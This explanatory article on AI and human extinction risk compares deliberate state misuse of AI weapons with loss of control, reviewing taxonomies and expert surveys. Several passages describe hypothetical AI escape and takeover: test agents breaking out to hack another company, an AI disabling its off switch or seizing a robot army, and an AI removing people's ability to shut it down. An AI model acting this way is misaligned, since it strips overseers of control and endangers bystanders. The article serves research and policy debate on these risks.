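No state has come close to killing every member of even one widely scattered people. Nazi Germany murdered about six million of Europe's roughly nine million Jews, and about 90 per cent of those in Poland, which it occupied for years and which had a working railway system. It was defeated before it could kill the rest. Individuals can also stay hidden for decades. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer who did not believe that the Second World War had ended, held out on a small Philippine island until 1974. Drones with heat-sensing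 cameras would make such hiding harder, but a state trying to kill everyone would have to search the whole planet.

### An attacker with unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, replied that RAND had set the wrong test. It argued that an AI would only have to kill or frighten enough people to gain control, rather than kill everybody in one campaign. The AI could then bring about extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 of its nine million inhabitants, or about 0.01 per cent.

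That percentage understates what it took to make the Netherlands surrender, because the Dutch army was already losing and Germany had threatened to bomb more cities. But the occupation that followed supports the Observatory's general point. Germany controlled the country's detailed population registers, and about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands were murdered. A government that controls a territory can find people far more easily than an army attacking from outside.

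A state at war does not have this kind of control. Its enemies are still fighting, neutral countries are outside its reach, and it has to win the war before it can take its time over the killing. Germany occupied the Netherlands for only five years. Human rulers also die, so their successors would have to keep pursuing extinction until the killing was finished. An AI that could copy itself and run without people might avoid these problems, so the Observatory's argument is much stronger for the machine it had in mind.

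If a state conquered the whole world with AI weapons, it would have the time that the Observatory describes, subjects to work for it, and nobody left to fight. The argument from leaders' self-interest would then apply fully, and the more likely result would be a lasting tyranny.

### How many people a nuclear winter could kill

A nuclear winter is a worldwide cooling caused by smoke from burning cities. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. If large fires push the smoke above the rain, into the stratosphere, it can stay there for years and block sunlight, so harvests fail even in countries far from the war.

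Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion, mostly through hunger. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes that another team, led by Jon Reisner, predicted that less soot would form and spread, with milder effects.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says that researchers largely agree on what would happen if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree on whether it would get there. University scientists mostly think it would, while critics at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, including Los Alamos, where Reisner works, mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their judgement. That is a reason to check their work carefully, but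 it does not show that their fire models are wrong.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review the US Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that scientists know too little about how much material in modern cities would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. Human decisions, such as whether countries kept trading food, add to the uncertainty. The committee also criticised some older studies for assuming that countries would fire their entire arsenals, when about half was more likely. Its own large scenario has 2,000 warheads, while Xia and colleagues' estimate of five billion deaths assumed 4,400. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

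This dispute matters a great deal for whether a nuclear war would cause civilisational collapse, but much less for whether it would cause extinction. Five billion deaths would leave about 3.3 billion people alive. If the effects were worse and 99 per cent of those people also died, 33 million would remain. The toll might also be lower if people found other food. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on foods that could make up for lost harvests, but says field trials under simulated nuclear-winter conditions are still needed.

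### Whether combined attacks would close the gap

An attacker could use several weapons together. RAND's researchers point out that a disease would not have to kill nearly everyone if other weapons then struck the survivors. In the worst case, a war might bring nuclear winter, an engineered epidemic and autonomous drones at once, after propaganda had destroyed people's trust in their governments.

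Suppose each of these disasters killed 90 per cent of the people still alive. Three in a row would leave 8.3 million survivors, and it would take seven to leave fewer than 1,000.

Real disasters would not combine this neatly, because nuclear weapons, contagious diseases and drones are all most dangerous in crowded places and would often kill the same people. Survivors of the first disaster would tend to be in remote areas, which would also be harder for the next one to reach. Later disasters might therefore kill a smaller share of the survivors than they would have of the original population.

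But one disaster can make the next one worse. Hungry people die more easily of disease, refugees spread it, and a government that has lost its officials cannot organise a quarantine. A small event can remove a protection that would have stopped a much larger disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a 1977 airport bombing that led to the deadliest accident in aviation history. Airliners diverted because of the bomb crowded a smaller airport on Tenerife, where two collided on the runway and 583 people died.

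Combined attacks are therefore much more dangerous than any single attack, but they mostly add to the risk of collapse. To kill the last isolated groups, an attacker would still have to pursue them or make the whole planet uninhabitable. Drones might be able to pursue them, but even Turchin's calculation for killing everyone assumed that all the drones were already in place. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed the literature on combined threats and still called extinction "a very high bar".

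### Whether a collapsed civilisation would recover

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say the likelihood that the survivors of a collapse would never rebuild is an open question. There has been no worldwide collapse to study, so both sides rely on rather indirect evidence.

Optimists can point out that survivors would have domesticated crops, books, tools and vast amounts of refined metal in the ruins. People in several parts of the world independently built cities with none of these advantages except crops they had domesticated themselves. Survivors would also be scattered across many regions, and only one group would have to succeed in rebuilding for its methods to spread.

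There are also reasons for pessimism. Industrial society arose only once, and it used coal and oil that lay close to the surface, much of which is now gone. Recovery can be very slow. Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants in the second century, and no European city was clearly that large again until London around 1800. Europe could learn from Asia and the Middle East, but after a worldwide collapse there might be no intact region to learn from.

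A long recovery would expose the survivors to other dangers. RAND's researchers warn that even if enough people survived to continue the species, the risk of extinction could be high, because they would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Natural disasters alone seem unlikely to kill them all quickly. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the human genus to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000, which implies a risk of at most about 1 per cent over 10,000 years.

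That estimate may understate the danger to survivors of a collapse. Early humans knew how to live without industry and did not face ruined farmland, leaking nuclear plants or engineered diseases. A single drought could also kill a population of a few thousand in one valley, while several million people spread over five continents would probably survive almost any natural disaster. The number of people who survived the war would therefore affect both how soon civilisation could recover and whether anyone lived long enough to rebuild it.

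## How deliberate misuse differs from loss of control

When a state attacks with AI weapons, people choose the target and give the order. Much of the writing on AI and extinction is about loss of control, in which an AI system does harm that nobody ordered. Both could involve the same drones and kill the same people, but preventing one may do nothing to prevent the other.

Misuse is harm done because a person or state directs an AI system toward a harmful end. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Both conditions are necessary for loss of control. If a drone flies toward the wrong village and its operator calls it back, it has acted against his wishes, but he still has control. Gunners cannot call back an artillery shell, but they have not lost control of it, because it is going where they sent it.

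Three questions help to tell misuse from loss of control:

1. Whose goal did the harm serve?
2. Did the system do what people told it to do?
3. Could someone still have stopped it?

In the clearest cases, all three answers lead to the same classification. It is misuse if a government orders drones to kill members of a minority, the drones obey, and officers could recall them at any time. An AI system that pursues a goal of its own, ignores its orders and disables its off switch is a case of loss of control.

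A single case can show signs of both misuse and loss of control. Suppose an army tells an AI system to win a war as fast as possible, and the system bombs cities because that is the fastest way. This suggests misuse, because the bombing serves the army's goal. But the generals never wanted cities bombed, and if the system has cut itself off from them to avoid jamming, they cannot stop it, which suggests loss of control. It is also unclear whether the system obeyed, since it followed the words of the order but not what the generals meant. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

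### How researchers classify the risks

Researchers have often divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division considers only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises from the incentives AI creates among actors rather than from one culprit or one malfunction.

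Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main historical example is the First World War. European armies relied on railway timetables that fitted together so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate the interpretation that this helped turn a crisis into a general war that few leaders wanted. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a war to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

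They also suggest recognising a structural risk by imagining that one person or government had behaved differently. If that would have removed most of the danger, the problem was misuse or an accident; if the danger would have been about the same, it was structural. One structural risk is that AI could make a government fear for its second-strike force and attack first with ordinary missiles, starting a nuclear war in which nobody used an AI weapon.

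Some accidents have structural causes too. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that braking too often would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was considering closing the project. Better software alone would not have removed that pressure. An army that expects a rival to automate its weapons may take similar risks.

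Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify risks by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. Russell is the computer scientist who helped to make *Slaughterbots*. The answers give six types of risk:

- No single institution is mainly responsible for the technology.
- The technology has a bigger effect than its creators expected.
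- The creators expected a large effect, but it turns out to be harmful.
- The creators do not care about the harm.
- Criminals use the technology as a weapon.
- States use it as a weapon.

States have their own category partly because the remedies differ. Critch and Russell say that technical safeguards against criminals could also hinder states without strong AI laboratories. They suggest much less for states that have such laboratories. Computer scientists can refuse to work on autonomous weapons, or try to build tools that help governments reach agreements.

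Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only events that kill all or nearly all humans. They ask whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI. They point out that *TASRA* does not consider how many humans are involved. The number matters for prevention because a few people with AI assistants might keep a plot secret, whereas a government still needs many people to cooperate.

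Their story about states shows how broadly they understand intention. In it, countries automate their industries, trade less and come to see one another as expendable. Tens of millions of drones guard the borders under fixed rules about when to attack. Leaders make these rules stricter to look tough during negotiations. When one side crosses a line, the automatic response crosses another, and leaders who try to stop the fighting look weak. The machines keep fighting until almost nobody is left.

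No one in this story wants everyone dead, but Critch and Tsimerman call it intentional because it begins with an intent to kill. They cite the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. The doctrine is about whom to blame, and is of little use in working out what could have prevented the deaths. The states attacked deliberately, but they did not want extinction or know it was practically certain, so they did not deliberately cause it. The stories are meant to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and they give no probabilities.

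*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, groups AI risks into four categories by the kind of remedy they need. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes are harms that the AI caused without realising it, and structural risks come from interactions in which no single agent is at fault. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, an AI that wanted to escape might recruit a criminal to steal a copy of it.

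Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. This definition makes sense for a company worried about its customers, but it leaves out a state that builds its own weapon and attacks with it as planned. The table shows where each of the four classifications places such an attack.

| Classification | What it turns on | Where a state's attack with its own AI weapons belongs |
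|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Whether the harm comes from unethical use, unintended behaviour or incentives | Misuse |
| Critch and Russell | Who caused the harm, and whether they acted together and deliberately | Use as a weapon by states |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Whether anyone intended to kill, and who | Intentional killing by states, if nearly everyone dies |
| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, has bad intent | No clear place, because the developer and the attacker are the same |

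Martin uses "misuse" more broadly than any of them, to mean any catastrophe that comes from human decisions rather than from an AI working against its operators. That includes an economic collapse caused by companies automating carelessly. Two researchers who estimate the probability of a misuse catastrophe may therefore mean very different things.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the three tests to six cases that are hard to classify. All of them are hypothetical.

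| Case | Whose goal did the harm serve? | Did the system do what people told it to do? | Could someone have stopped it? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state uses a swarm as planned but cannot recall it | The state's | Yes | No | Misuse |
| A false alarm triggers an automatic retaliation system | Nobody's | Yes, but on false information | Only if a person has to approve the launch | Accident, and loss of control if no person can step in |
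| Hackers seize a robot army | The hackers' | It obeyed the hackers and disobeyed its owner | The hackers could, but the owner could not | Misuse by the hackers |
| An AI seizes the same army | The AI's | No | No | Loss of control |
| An obedient AI adviser gives advice that leads to war | The leader's, if anyone's | Yes | Yes, the leader could have rejected the advice | Human misjudgement, or misuse if the leader wanted the war |
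| Two militaries each delegate sensibly and together lose control | Nobody's | Yes, on both sides | Neither side could stop the fighting alone | Structural risk |

A government may choose a drone swarm that it cannot recall, because drones that accept no radio signals cannot be jammed either. As long as the government wants the attack to continue, it has not lost control in the sense defined here. But if the enemy surrendered an hour after the launch, the drones would go on killing against the wishes of the people who sent them, and the attack would turn from misuse into loss of control. Landmines cause a similar problem, since they can kill people decades after the armies that laid them have made peace. The best time to prevent such deaths is before the launch, so it makes more sense to treat the whole attack as misuse.

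The retaliation system resembles Kahn's doomsday machine, or a version of Perimeter that needed no crew. Its owners wanted it to fire only after a real attack, so a launch on a false alarm is against their wishes even though the machine worked as programmed. A president who ordered retaliation after the same false alarm could cause just as many deaths. Better sensors would help in both cases, but requiring a person to approve every launch would help only with the machine.

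Turchin imagines two scenarios, one in which hackers take over a robot army along with self-driving cars, home robots and power plants, and another in which an AI takes over existing military machines. The two attacks could look the same to their victims. From the owner's point of view, the hackers' attack is also a loss of control. It still differs from the AI's attack because the hackers want something, live somewhere and could call off the robots. If they work for another government, a threat against that government might make them stop. A victim who could not tell which attack had happened might threaten a hostile government that had nothing to do with it, or retaliate against the army's owner.

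A leader who follows an AI's bad advice has made an ordinary human error, but responsibility is harder to assign when governments rely on the same kind of AI adviser for years. Critch and Russell tell a story about software that helps governments negotiate treaties. Its makers train it to increase how much people use it. It learns to settle small disputes in ways that please officials, while making the agreements between countries ever more complex. Eventually the governments cannot manage foreign affairs without it, trade declines and wars become more frequent.

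At the beginning of that story any government could stop using the software, but by the end no country can negotiate its way out. So the answer to the third question can change from yes to no without anyone noticing when it happened. The software did what its makers had trained it to do, and nobody used it to cause harm. Critch and Russell class the story as a case of well-meant technology having worse effects than its creators expected.

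The last case is a flash war between two countries. Each government could switch off its own weapons, but would then have no defence against the other's. More obedient machines would not help, because both sides' machines are already obeying. The choice to automate may also have been reasonable. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would automate only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put it at a disadvantage. If the adversaries reason in the same way, one mistaken report about either side could lead both to automate.

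### AI agents that break out of a test

Suppose a company tests how well a group of AI agents can hack, on computers it intends to keep isolated. The agents find a way out and break into another company's systems because they expect to find something there that will help them do well on the test.

No operator wanted the intrusion. The agents had permission to use their hacking skills within the test, but not to attack another company. On the first two questions, the intrusion is therefore much closer to loss of control than to misuse.

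The third question is harder. The company might be able to stop the agents the whole time but not know for days that it needed to. If an automated army attacked on its own, its owner might have only minutes to notice.

AI agents that had escaped from a test could carry out an intrusion, but a foreign government could also order agents to carry out the same intrusion, and the victim might have trouble telling which had happened. Sanctions or threats against that government might prevent another attack, but they would make no sense against escaped agents.

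### Threatening a state and threatening an AI

A threat works only if its target believes it, can comply and values something that the threatener can destroy. Leaders usually have cities, armies and families to lose. They can also sign treaties, admit inspectors and talk to their enemies during a crisis. These methods often fail, but people have centuries of experience with them.

Nobody knows whether threats of retaliation would deter an AI that had escaped human control. It might have no territory to attack and might keep copies of itself on computers in many countries. But an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being destroyed, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals make some of the same things useful, such as survival, money and power. Such an AI might therefore give way to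 a credible threat to switch it off.

But the same AI would have a reason to take away people's ability to switch it off. Deterrence might therefore work for a while and then fail when it was most needed. If the AI was more powerful than all of humanity, people would have nothing to threaten it with. It would also be hard to make a deal with such an AI, because people would need a way to check that it was keeping its side.

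### Why making AI obedient does not prevent misuse

An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that success in making AI aligned would create a danger of its own. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. Their argument has two parts:

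1. If an AGI is misaligned, its goals differ from the ones its designers intended. Power and resources would help it with almost any goal, so it has a reason to take them from people, and it may be able to.
2. If an AGI is aligned, it does what its controllers want. They would then have more power than any existing technology gives, and could use it to conquer or kill everyone else.

Some argue that people can carry out a harmful plan with an AI only if it follows instructions reliably, just as a dictator could not conquer the world with an army that ignored him. Misuse on this scale therefore depends on alignment having at least partly succeeded.

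The first part has attracted two main objections. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power may not help an AI much more than a moderate amount, because taking over the world has drawbacks and a specialised method will often achieve a goal more directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a very capable AI could use the direct method and seek power as well, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in other ways. They think extreme power is especially useful for goals with no limit in time or space, such as "maximise pleasure", which could use up any amount of resources, unlike "have fun tonight".

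The other objection is that training might give an AGI a collection of habits that different situations trigger, rather than one overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system would probably still be able to plan, and that training selects habits because they are useful, so the habits could include seeking power. They call their argument credible rather than established, and say settling it would take a great deal of evidence.

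The second part needs fewer assumptions when applied to states at war. A government does not need AGI to misuse an obedient weapon, since a swarm of fairly simple drones could carry out a massacre. Today's unreliable software gives commanders a reason to hold back, because a drone that cannot tell people apart may attack their own soldiers. Solving that problem would make accidents rarer, but it would also give a cautious general less reason to refuse the weapon.

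Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some forms of alignment could in principle avoid increasing the danger of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly do increase it. One possibility is an AI that refuses some orders. Companies already train models to refuse harmful requests, and Shah and colleagues combine this with monitoring, restricted access and protection against theft. These measures work because the company does not share a criminal user's goals, but a state that builds its own weapons can leave them all out.

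A weapon that always obeys its government would carry out a genocide if ordered to. A state could instead build weapons that refuse to massacre civilians, much as German officials in 1945 refused to destroy their own country's bridges. But the government would not fully control such weapons, and they might refuse orders they should obey or refuse for the wrong reasons. They would need very good judgement, and nobody has shown how to give a machine judgement that both a government and its potential victims would trust.

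### Weapons that an AI could take over

A robot army built for war could also help an AI that nobody controls. RAND's researchers thought an AI would need control of physical systems to cause extinction, and a large automated army would provide some of that control. Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had assumed that a superintelligence could make its own weapons after working out how proteins fold. Turchin suggested in 2018 that a less capable AI might not have time for this and would use existing military machines instead. AI has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, but no AI has used this to build an army, so existing weapons still look easier to use.

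Turchin also thinks that once a standing robot army exists, even an unintelligent program could cause extinction by directing the machines to find a person, kill them and repeat. He concludes that researchers' worries about killer drones and about superintelligence are not really separate. He adds that a drone catastrophe might happen first, because it requires simpler technology, and prevent superintelligence from ever being built.

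The three instructions leave out most of the difficulty. The machines would already have to be able to recognise people, reach them, and get fuel and repairs. The program would also have to break into the army's networks, which may be separate from one another, so it might seize only some of the machines. The argument is more convincing for smaller disasters, in which a fairly simple program would need to control only part of an army for a few hours.

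Protecting an army from takeover can make it harder for its owner to control. A drone with no radio link is difficult for hackers or an AI to seize in flight, but its owner cannot recall it. A recall command would let the owner end an attack, but an intruder could forge it. An army that wants both protection from takeover and the ability to recall its drones has to keep the link secure while an enemy is trying to break or jam it.

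### Whether the distinction misleads

Some researchers think the contrast between misuse and accidents does more harm than good. Krueger (2023) argues in a LessWrong post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses people who ignored an obvious danger. He also objects that "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, when almost nobody wants that. In his view, the problem is usually that somewhat selfish people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

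*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives an example that could count as misuse, misalignment and accident at once. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but his business will struggle without one. He buys it, and eventually the AI systems use all the world's resources for their own purposes. This is misuse because Bob knowingly chose the outcome, and misalignment because the outcome serves the AI systems' own goals. It may also be an accident on the part of the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob.

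Similarly, a general might adopt automated weapons to win the next war while suspecting that nobody will be able to control them in the long run. There is no single answer to whose goal the resulting harm served, because it required both the general's choice and the machines' behaviour. Grace thinks this is a natural way for the future to be destroyed.

Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, replied to Krueger in the comments that calling a product's failure an accident often does assign blame, as when people held Boeing responsible for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody had done anything wrong. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that people still need a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its operators' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to. He found that newcomers often assume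 he means the second, even after he has explained many times that he means the first.

Rob Bensinger, who also works on AI safety, considered someone who tries to become a dictator using an AI he cannot control. Bensinger would count the result as an accident, since the person's aims matter little if he has no means of achieving them. This is a useful correction to the first test, because a ruler may start with a plan for conquest and end up with an AI that pursues something else. By then, threatening the ruler would achieve nothing.

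By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than they had seemed. Byrnes accepted that "misuse" and "accident" did not cover every case. He gave the example of two countries that use AGI to fight each other, each accepting some bystander deaths, until everyone has died in the crossfire. He would call this neither misuse nor an accident. Krueger objected mainly to treating the two terms as the only options, and did not claim that people's intentions never matter.

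The distinction is worth keeping mainly because it affects which countermeasures people should choose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists countermeasures for different kinds of risk. Those for intentional harm include customer identity checks and better protection against theft. Those for unintentional harm include accountability and the study of past failures, and those for harm that arises among several agents include mapping how the agents affect one another. Even "intentional harm" is too broad a category for choosing a remedy, because customer checks will not stop a government that builds its own drones.

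The six cases need different remedies too. Pressure on a government might stop it from launching a swarm it cannot recall, but would not prevent a false alarm. Secure networks would help protect a robot army from both hackers and an AI, whatever their aims. Two rivals whose weapons might set each other off would need to agree on limits, because a state that slowed its weapons down alone would fear losing the next battle.

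## How experts weigh war and misuse against loss of control

Neither a state's AI weapons nor an AI system beyond human control has ever caused a global catastrophe, so researchers can't compare the two dangers by counting past cases and instead ask experts for probabilities. The answers are judgements that depend on the event and period in question, what respondents have to assume, and who they are. Turchin's 1 per cent estimate for extinction through drone swarms, for example, has no time period, so it is hard to compare with an estimate for this century.

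Some surveys ask for a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. If an expert thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe, and a 15 per cent chance that any such catastrophe would be a war, her estimate for that kind of war is 1.5 per cent. Quoting the 15 per cent without its condition makes the danger look ten times as large.

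### What AI safety researchers thought in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, made an early attempt to compare war directly with loss of control. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then estimate the probability of each of five scenarios:

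- Superintelligence: a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking: training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and humans end up extinct or permanently powerless.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue what is easy to measure rather than what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.
- War: people fight a war that is "exacerbated by developments in AI", and it ends in an existential catastrophe.
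- Misuse: "Intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors causes an existential catastrophe", excluding wars that AI brought about.

The median for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. War and misuse were therefore each rated about as likely as any one way of losing control to AI. But the survey listed three such ways, and the median respondent gave them 50 per cent in total.

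Respondents disagreed widely, although the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three of the options. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair dice).

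Clarke and colleagues published only a summary, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the full results. It reports that the median respondent put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 per cent. The mean share assigned to each of the five scenarios was between 15 and 18 per cent, so a rough estimate for a catastrophe through war would be 1.5 to 1.8 per cent. But individual estimates of the overall chance ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Applying the same share to those extremes would give war a probability of about one in 6,000 at the low end and one in six at the high end.

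The survey's definition of war is broad. The catastrophe must be caused immediately by deliberate human action and must be one that would not have happened without developments in AI. A nuclear war fought without drones could qualify. The misuse category is just as broad, since it covers terrorists as well as governments. A state's massacre of people with drones would count as war or misuse depending on the circumstances, so neither figure gives the chance that a state will destroy civilisation with AI weapons.

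It was also unclear which catastrophes the survey counted as due to AI. Its definition covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI could have prevented, had someone built one. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

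The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered before ChatGPT existed and before Ukraine and Russia began making drones by the million.

### Martin's review of misuse

Martin started his 2024 review from the 2020 survey and also read what respondents had written about "other" scenarios, which included failures of automated infrastructure and a slow erosion of values and institutions. He sorted most catastrophes that come from human decisions into war, totalitarianism and decay, where decay means a gradual weakening of society that leaves it more vulnerable to other dangers. He scored each scenario from 1 to 10 on how likely it was and, separately, on how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. The table shows his overall ratings.

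| Class | Plausibility | Severity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High | Past wars show how a conflict can lead to mass destruction |
| Totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high | Totalitarian states are rare, but a stable one that ruled the world could last |
| Decay | High | Moderate to low | Crises are likely, but few have a clear path to an existential catastrophe |

Martin concluded that war was the biggest of the three threats. But he thought the spread of cheap, highly destructive weapons to terrorists, which he counted as decay, might be a comparable threat. He also counted large-scale manipulation mostly as decay, and expected it to worsen other dangers rather than cause an existential catastrophe by itself.

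The scores are one reviewer's intuitive ratings, meant to help researchers decide what to study, and are weaker evidence than a survey would be. Martin also left out loss of control and assumed AI would be obedient enough for misuse to be the main concern. His review therefore cannot show that war is more dangerous than loss of control.

Drones are only a small part of why he ranks war first. In his main war scenario, China invades Taiwan, and the fighting involves biological weapons, advanced nuclear weapons and cyberattacks as well as drone swarms. Another scenario begins with a false alarm from a Russian monitoring system, so no one in it sets out to cause destruction.

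Martin put autonomous drones more than five years away, behind biological weapons and cyberattacks, partly because armies are slow to develop and buy new equipment. That reason already looked doubtful in 2024, given how many drones Ukraine and Russia were making, although most of them still had pilots. He worries about biological weapons mainly because of terrorists, noting that states have generally shown little interest in weapons with so little tactical use. A ranking of threats from states alone might therefore put drones higher.

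### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. These experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be by 2030, each rating only the risks in their own fields. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of a similar scale to things such as democracy or privacy.

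The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks. The last column gives the average if governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | With no new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
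| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Weapons and cyberattacks scored about four percentage points higher than AI with conflicting goals, the category closest to loss of control. This is weak evidence that experts consider weapons the greater danger before 2030, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 per cent) includes the figure for conflicting goals, and the groups of experts who rated the two risks only partly overlapped. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

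The categories do not fit well with the distinction between misuse and loss of control. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers both a lone hacker and a government with an army of drones. Dangerous capabilities can cause harm through misuse, an AI's own goals or accident. The false information category covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently. Deliberate propaganda and surveillance fall under a separate category, which 22.1 per cent of experts named among their top three risks.

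The financial threshold may also have raised the figures. One expert wrote that cyberattacks using AI already cost far more than "$20b per year", a catastrophic level the expert had apparently calculated by dividing $100 billion by the five years of the study. On that reading, ordinary cybercrime could add up to a catastrophe without killing anyone. A high score for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore be a poor measure of the chance of a war that kills millions.

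### How the threshold changes the ranking

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths rather than one million. The Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks is at least 60 times higher. The different threshold probably explains much of the gap, but the choice of participants may also contribute. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, often give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes than specialists do.

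Forecasters can reasonably rank nuclear war as more dangerous than AI or less, depending on whether they are asked about mass death or human extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster gave nuclear war about a 4 per cent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI about 2 per cent. For human extinction, the same group put AI at about 0.4 per cent and nuclear war at about 0.07 per cent. The reversal fits the evidence that a nuclear war would leave many survivors.

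### Who answers, and what the question mentions

The choice of respondents can affect estimates more than the exact wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among an audience at Harvard University who answered a very similar question before an event on the subject. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, though AI had also advanced in the two years between the surveys.

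The ranking of dangers also depends on who is surveyed. In the 2020 survey, governance researchers were more concerned about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more concerned about AI that pursues the wrong goals. Astral Codex Ten estimated the difference from the graphs as roughly 15 per cent versus 10 per cent. People may choose a field because they already worry about its dangers, or come to worry about the dangers they study. In either case, inviting more governance researchers would probably have given war a higher ranking.

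Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) compared experts with the public in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. In October 2023 they invited 8,000 people who had written machine-learning papers, of whom 118 completed the survey, and recruited 396 registered American voters. Both groups rated how likely 18 scenarios were within "a decade or two", and how harmful they would be. Voters thought misuse more likely and more harmful than the experts did. Both groups thought existential risks such as collapse were less likely than economic or ethical problems, but more harmful.

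The questions about misuse covered terrorists and cyberattacks. Questions about states came under geopolitics and covered events well short of collapse. Any direct fighting between US and Chinese forces, even a brief clash at sea, would count if an AI arms race had caused it. A deepfake campaign to sway one election would count as information warfare. The question about collapse gave the example of people losing control of an automated food supply, which may have led respondents to think more about automation than war.

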